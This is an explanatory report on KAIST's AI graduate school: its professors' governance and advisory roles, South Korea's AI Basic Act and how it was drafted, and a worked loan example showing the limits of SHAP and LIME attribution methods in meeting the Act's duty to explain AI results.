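Min Wonki has the strongest formal credentials in AI governance of anyone at the school. He is an invited professor there and a former MSIT vice minister who led work on the National AI Strategy. He also chaired the AI expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the OECD committee that produced its AI Principles, according to ITIF's *Wonki Min*. Before that, he chaired a 2014 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

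Nearly all of this comes from Min's earlier career. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, a few months before the graduate school opened, so the school can take no credit for them. It did gain a colleague who knows how ministries and international bodies work. The date Min joined does not seem to be public, but he signed the slides for a 2026 lecture, *Global AI Governance*, with his title at the school. In them he argues that countries broadly agree on principles for AI but struggle to put them into practice, partly because the technology also has military uses. The lecture shows that someone at the school teaches about governance, but there is no sign that Min has advised the government on AI safety since joining.

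In February 2026 Kim Ju-ho became one of 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI outside the military. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, according to Min's slides. The Korea Times' *Korean professor selected as member of new UN AI panel* (2026) gives Kim's department as the School of Computing, but KAIST's *Juho Kim* also lists Kim as an affiliate faculty member of the graduate school. The school can therefore claim a connection, though Kim's main post, like Oh's, is in the School of Computing. In May 2026 Kim gave a presentation at the first meeting of an MSIT council on science, technology and the future of AI, according to DigitalToday.

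Choi Moon-jung of another KAIST unit, the Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy, joined an advisory board for the ITU's "AI for Good" summit in July 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Moonjung Choi of KAIST Appointed as Sole Korean Advisory Board Member*.

Two more of the graduate school's professors, Choi Jaesik and Joo Jaegul, have held advisory or public roles outside the government. In April 2024 both were among 16 co-chairs of a civil-society forum on AI, according to Asia Economy's *"AI into Civil Society" Founding of Gasulyeon AI Future Forum*. The forum started a month before the summit, but no known record connects the two. In July 2025 Joo joined a six-person committee advising the public broadcaster KBS on AI, according to Asia Economy's *KBS Establishes 'AI Broadcasting Innovation Advisory Committee' Led by Chairperson Choi Eunsoo*.

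The table gives each person's unit at the time, where the records show it.

| Person | Unit at the time | Body | Role | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Wonki | Not yet at the graduate school | OECD AI expert group | Chair | By 2019 |
| Min Wonki | Not yet at the graduate school | MSIT | Vice minister | Before joining the school |
| Oh Hye-yeon | KAIST, unit not given | Presidential Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee | Member | From March 2020 |
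| Oh Hye-yeon | School of Computing | Scientific report led by Bengio | Participant, exact role not given | 2024 |
| Choi Jaesik and Joo Jaegul | Graduate school | Civil-society AI forum | Co-chairs | April 2024 |
| Oh Hye-yeon | School of Computing | National AI Committee | Chair, safety and trust | From September 2024 |
| Oh Hye-yeon | KAIST AI institute, as director | Korea AISI opening | Guest | 27 November 2024 |
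| Choi Moon-jung | Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy | ITU "AI for Good" summit | Advisory board member | July 2025 |
| Joo Jaegul | Graduate school | KBS AI advisory committee | Member | July 2025 |
| Kim Kee-eung | Graduate school | National AI Strategy Committee | Member, talent | Some time between September 2025 and November 2026 |
| Kim Ju-ho | School of Computing, affiliate of the graduate school | UN scientific panel on AI | Member | From February 2026 |
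| Shin Jinwoo | Graduate school | National AI Strategy Committee | Chair, technology innovation and infrastructure | In post September 2026 |
| Shin Jinwoo | Graduate school | Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology | Deliberative member | Date not given |

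## The AI Basic Act and the school's research on explaining AI decisions

The AI Basic Act has more provisions for promoting AI than for regulating it. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the Act's rules cover transparency, the safety of very large models, and high-impact AI. The rules on high-impact AI are most closely related to the graduate school's research. Companies that provide such AI must explain its results as far as is technically feasible, and the school's Choi Jaesik specialises in explaining AI.

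### What the Act requires

Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) translates the Act's main articles. A company must tell users in advance if a product runs on high-impact AI or on generative AI, which produces things like text and images. It must also label what generative AI produces and ensure that users can clearly recognise realistic fake sound, images and video. These duties apply to companies that provide AI, not to ordinary users, who make most deepfakes.

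The enforcement decree sets the computing threshold for the Act's safety rules on very large models at 10^26 calculations. This is the total for the whole of training, although *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a number of calculations per second. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents and report to MSIT. In early 2026 no Korean model reached the threshold, and Park expected only a few American ones to exceed it.

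AI counts as high-impact under the Act if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas the Act lists. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives these areas as including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear sites, transport, school assessment, and decisions such as hiring and loans. A provider must check whether its product qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it does, the provider needs plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, as well as human oversight and records showing that it has met these requirements. It should also try to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law bans no uses of AI outright.

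The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum, 35 million euros, is about 2,000 times as much. MSIT can directly fine a company for failing to tell users about AI in advance, or a large foreign company for having no representative in South Korea. It can fine a company for failing to explain results only if the company ignores a corrective order, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

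MSIT has put off these fines and most investigations for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Before the law took effect, IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* called this a "multi-year" grace period. In July 2026, Lee still regarded an extension past January 2027 as undecided, so "at least one year" is the safer description.

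The law includes incentives to attract foreign AI experts, and a later amendment lets universities and companies set up AI research institutes with MSIT's approval. Both measures might help KAIST, but the school's training grant dates from 2019 and did not depend on the law. Article 12 of the law gave the existing Korea AISI a legal basis.

### Who shaped the law

MSIT had one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency, draft the law. Between 2020 and 2023 it also set up four task forces to help, mainly of practising lawyers, scholars and other specialists. Members of the parliament that sat until 2024 proposed eleven bills. A subcommittee merged them into one in February 2023, but that bill lapsed after citizens' groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, particularly to a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later. Nineteen bills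 followed in the next parliament. The science committee merged them on 26 November 2024, a month before the final vote.

That committee had held a public hearing on 24 September 2024. Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* lists four speakers, none from KAIST: law professor Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, research professor Yoo Seung-ik of Handong University, the head of LG's AI research institute, and a lawyer. Choi wanted exemptions that would let companies train AI on personal data and copyrighted works. Yoo criticized the bills for not making clear who had which duties or where people harmed by AI could complain.

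Choi Kyung-jin also led the next attempt to change the law. On 25 February 2025 the Korean AI law association, whose president was Choi, formed a group of 65 experts to study amendments, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Only Choi and Park, who chaired one of the group's five subcommittees, can be identified from accounts of it, so the other 63 could have included members of the graduate school.

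MSIT set up another task force of about 80 experts for the decree and guidelines, and divided the guidelines among four organisations, none of them a university. The National Information Society Agency took the guideline on what counts as high-impact AI. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, took the guidelines on operators' duties and transparency. The Korea Information Society Development Institute took the one on assessing effects on basic rights, and Korea AISI took the one on very large models.

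There is no known record of anyone from the graduate school taking part in the hearing, the amendment group or the drafting of the decree and guidelines. This is stronger evidence that the school was absent from the hearing, where the speakers' names are known, than from the expert groups, whose members are mostly unnamed.

One KAIST professor did help shape the plan to amend the Act. This was again Oh Hye-yeon, whose department in 2024 was the School of Computing. Oh chaired the National AI Strategy Committee's division on global cooperation. Park, who belonged to the same division and saw the work, writes that Oh played a significant role in shaping Item 34 of the government's AI action plan, which requires MSIT to amend the law. Park also writes that other computer scientists took little interest in the burdens the Act might impose. If so, one would expect few people from the graduate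 school to have joined the debate.

### Explaining a loan decision

The Act requires a provider's explanation plan to cover the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. Article 3 gives people affected by AI a right to ask for a clear explanation, where this is technically and reasonably feasible. The effect of both provisions depends on how well anyone can explain a model.

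A common method is feature attribution, which divides a model's result among its inputs. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who gets at least 60 points from a scoring model. The model starts at 40, adds 8 points for each million won of monthly income and subtracts 10 for each payment missed in the past year. An applicant who earns 3 million won and has missed two payments gets 40 + 24 − 20 = 44 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

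To explain the refusal, the method needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. A typical applicant who earns 4 million won and has missed no payments would get 72 points. Of the 28-point gap, 8 points come from lower income and 20 from the missed payments, so the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal.

A different baseline can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Someone with no income and no missed payments gets 40 points. Compared with that person, the applicant gains 24 points from income and loses 20 from missed payments, so income now counts in the applicant's favour instead of being a reason for refusal. One of Choi Jaesik's doctoral students raised this problem in a lecture on financial models, listed in KAIST's *2025 XAI Tutorial*. The student argued that existing ways of speeding up the calculation often use arbitrary baselines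 such as zero or the average.

Real models also respond to combinations of inputs. Suppose this one takes off another 12 points if someone both earns less than 3.5 million won and has missed a payment. The applicant now gets 32, which is 40 points below the typical applicant. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, changes the inputs one at a time from the typical applicant's values to this applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect.

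| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −8 | −32 |
| Missed payments first | −20 | −20 |
| Average | −14 | −26 |

The averages add up to the right total, but they could mislead the applicant. Without the missed payments, the score would be 64 and the bank would lend, because the extra penalty would disappear too. But an applicant told that the missed payments lowered the score by 26 points would expect a score of 58 without them, just too low for a loan.

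LIME, another common method, makes altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the scores. If the alterations are small, every copy receives the 12-point penalty, so the formula can't reveal it. Neither method shows whether the model should have used an input. If a model used postcodes as a stand-in for income, an accurate attribution would include the postcode without showing why it mattered.

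Researchers have no agreed measure of how good an explanation is, as another of Choi's students noted in a lecture listed in KAIST's *2024 XAI Tutorial*. This complicates a law that depends on what is technically feasible. Attribution numbers are easy to produce for most models, so a company could offer figures like those in the table as its explanation, and MSIT would have no standard test for rejecting them.

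### Choi Jaesik's explainable AI centre

Choi has directed KAIST's explainable AI centre since 2019. He also heads the KAIST research centre in Seongnam that co-hosts the explainable AI centre's courses, and most of the lecturers have been his students at the graduate school. The school therefore has a clearer claim to this work than to most of the work credited to KAIST.

The centre describes itself as the country's largest group of researchers in the field. It has built PnP XAI, software that helps developers apply explanation methods to their own models without knowing the field well. One of Choi's students has worked with a hospital to predict acute kidney injury and explain the likely causes for each patient. The student who lectured on financial models proposed choosing baselines more systematically and doing some of the calculation in advance so that explanations are fast enough for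 regulated industries. This should make baselines less arbitrary but would not solve the problem of inputs that interact.

The centre's November 2024 course had 16 sessions and ended four days before the science committee merged the bills. On the last day, a lawyer spoke about AI regulation. The December 2025 course gave more time to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts inside a model that cause its outputs. This research might eventually give better explanations than attribution methods like SHAP, which treat the model as a closed box. The course also covered trustworthy AI "for technological regulation and policy innovation", and one lecturer, a student of Choi's, was studying standards for explainable AI and how to comply with regulation.

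People at the school clearly pay attention to AI regulation. The 2024 course description linked growing interest in explaining AI decisions to new legislation. According to KAIST, the school's Seong Joon Oh described regulatory compliance in a 2026 talk as another constraint on using AI in sensitive fields. Neither statement is a position on the AI Basic Act itself.

According to Park, MSIT credits a guide from the Telecommunications Technology Association, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and the EU's AI Act as sources for the guideline on operators' duties. It does not credit the centre, but the centre's work could have influenced the association's guide or one of the other guidelines. Park describes the duties as broad procedures, so companies can probably choose their own explanation methods, including the centre's.

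Choi has also been chief executive of the company Ineeji since 2019. Stricter rules on explaining AI decisions could create business for people in his field, so he would have a conflict of interest if he advised on the law. He is not named in the accounts of its drafting.

It is still unclear whether the school and Korea AISI have done research together. The law gives them no obvious reason to, because the institute's guideline covers very large models, while the duty to explain results applies to high-impact AI. The centre's 2025 course also had no speaker from the institute. But joint papers could exist, and their grant acknowledgements would be the best place to look for a connection. For example, the acknowledgements in Park's critique of the Act show that 5% of its funding came from the AI graduate school programme at Seoul National University. The same programme funds KAIST's school,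 so it has paid for a little research on AI law, though at another university.

### Whom the law protects

Park mainly criticizes MSIT's guidelines for protecting the wrong people. Most of the Act's duties are towards "users", and the guidelines count a company that buys AI for its own work as a user. In the loan example, the firm that built the scoring model would have to protect the bank but not the applicant. (Park's own example is hiring software and job applicants.) The EU's law would require both the developer and the bank to protect the applicant.

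According to Park, MSIT chose this reading to spare the many companies that merely use AI, and used guidelines to avoid amending the Act. Park compares AI to pollution and points out that environmental law protects everyone a product might harm, not only its buyers. A bank can also protect itself through its contract with the developer, but a loan applicant has no such contract.

The criticism is persuasive, though Park has a stake in it, having led the drafting of an amendment proposal that became a model for Item 34. The applicant has some protection, since the guideline on operators' duties also recommends considering affected people and Article 3 lets them ask for an explanation. But DLA Piper does not list violating that right among the grounds for an investigation or a fine, so it may be hard to enforce.

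Many companies, by contrast, worried in early 2025 that the Act's vague terms could cover every AI developer. In a survey that December, 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply, according to Lee. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for outside customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) (roughly, "Regulating even in-house AI?"). MSIT's guidelines already seem to exempt much in-house use, but they do not bind the courts, so the federation has reason to want the exemption in the law itself.

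Both complaints can be right, since the law could overburden small firms that resell AI and still do too little for the loan applicant. Park, too, thinks the guidelines overburden these firms, because they must monitor the AI's effects on people they never deal with.

A senior MSIT official told Asia Economy in March 2025 that the government had decided to pass the law first and improve it later because AI was growing so fast, and promised to listen to industry and civic groups. In January 2026 the ministry added that few uses of AI apart from highly automated cars yet counted as high-impact, and that the rules were meant for future risks. This answers the companies better than it answers Park, because if hardly any AI qualifies, the law places little burden on companies but also provides little protection. For now, the law also creates little demand for the explanations that Choi's centre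 studies.

### Amendments in 2026

Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure what it required. By late September, MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) (roughly, "Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act"). Many companies were also confused about what counts as high-impact AI.

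Amendments to the AI Basic Act in force since 21 July direct public bodies to give AI products priority when buying, and provide support for people at risk of being left behind by AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) (roughly, "Half a year of the AI Basic Act"). Members of parliament proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August, according to iNews24's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026) (roughly, "From managing high-risk AI to easing labelling rules"). Some would tighten the law, for example by letting the state designate dangerous models or by treating AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Another would loosen it by removing the labelling requirement for simple edits such as colour correction.

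ZDNet Korea's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026; roughly, "AI legislation to put amending existing laws first") reported that the National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defence and security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation.

Item 34 already directs MSIT to replace "users" with "affected people" in the Act and to clarify which companies have which duties. The ministry has set up a task force on amendments, but Park is unsure how much of the item the ministry will adopt. If parliament makes the change, loan applicants could claim the explanations that now go to banks, and methods like SHAP would have to produce explanations that people without technical training can understand and use.
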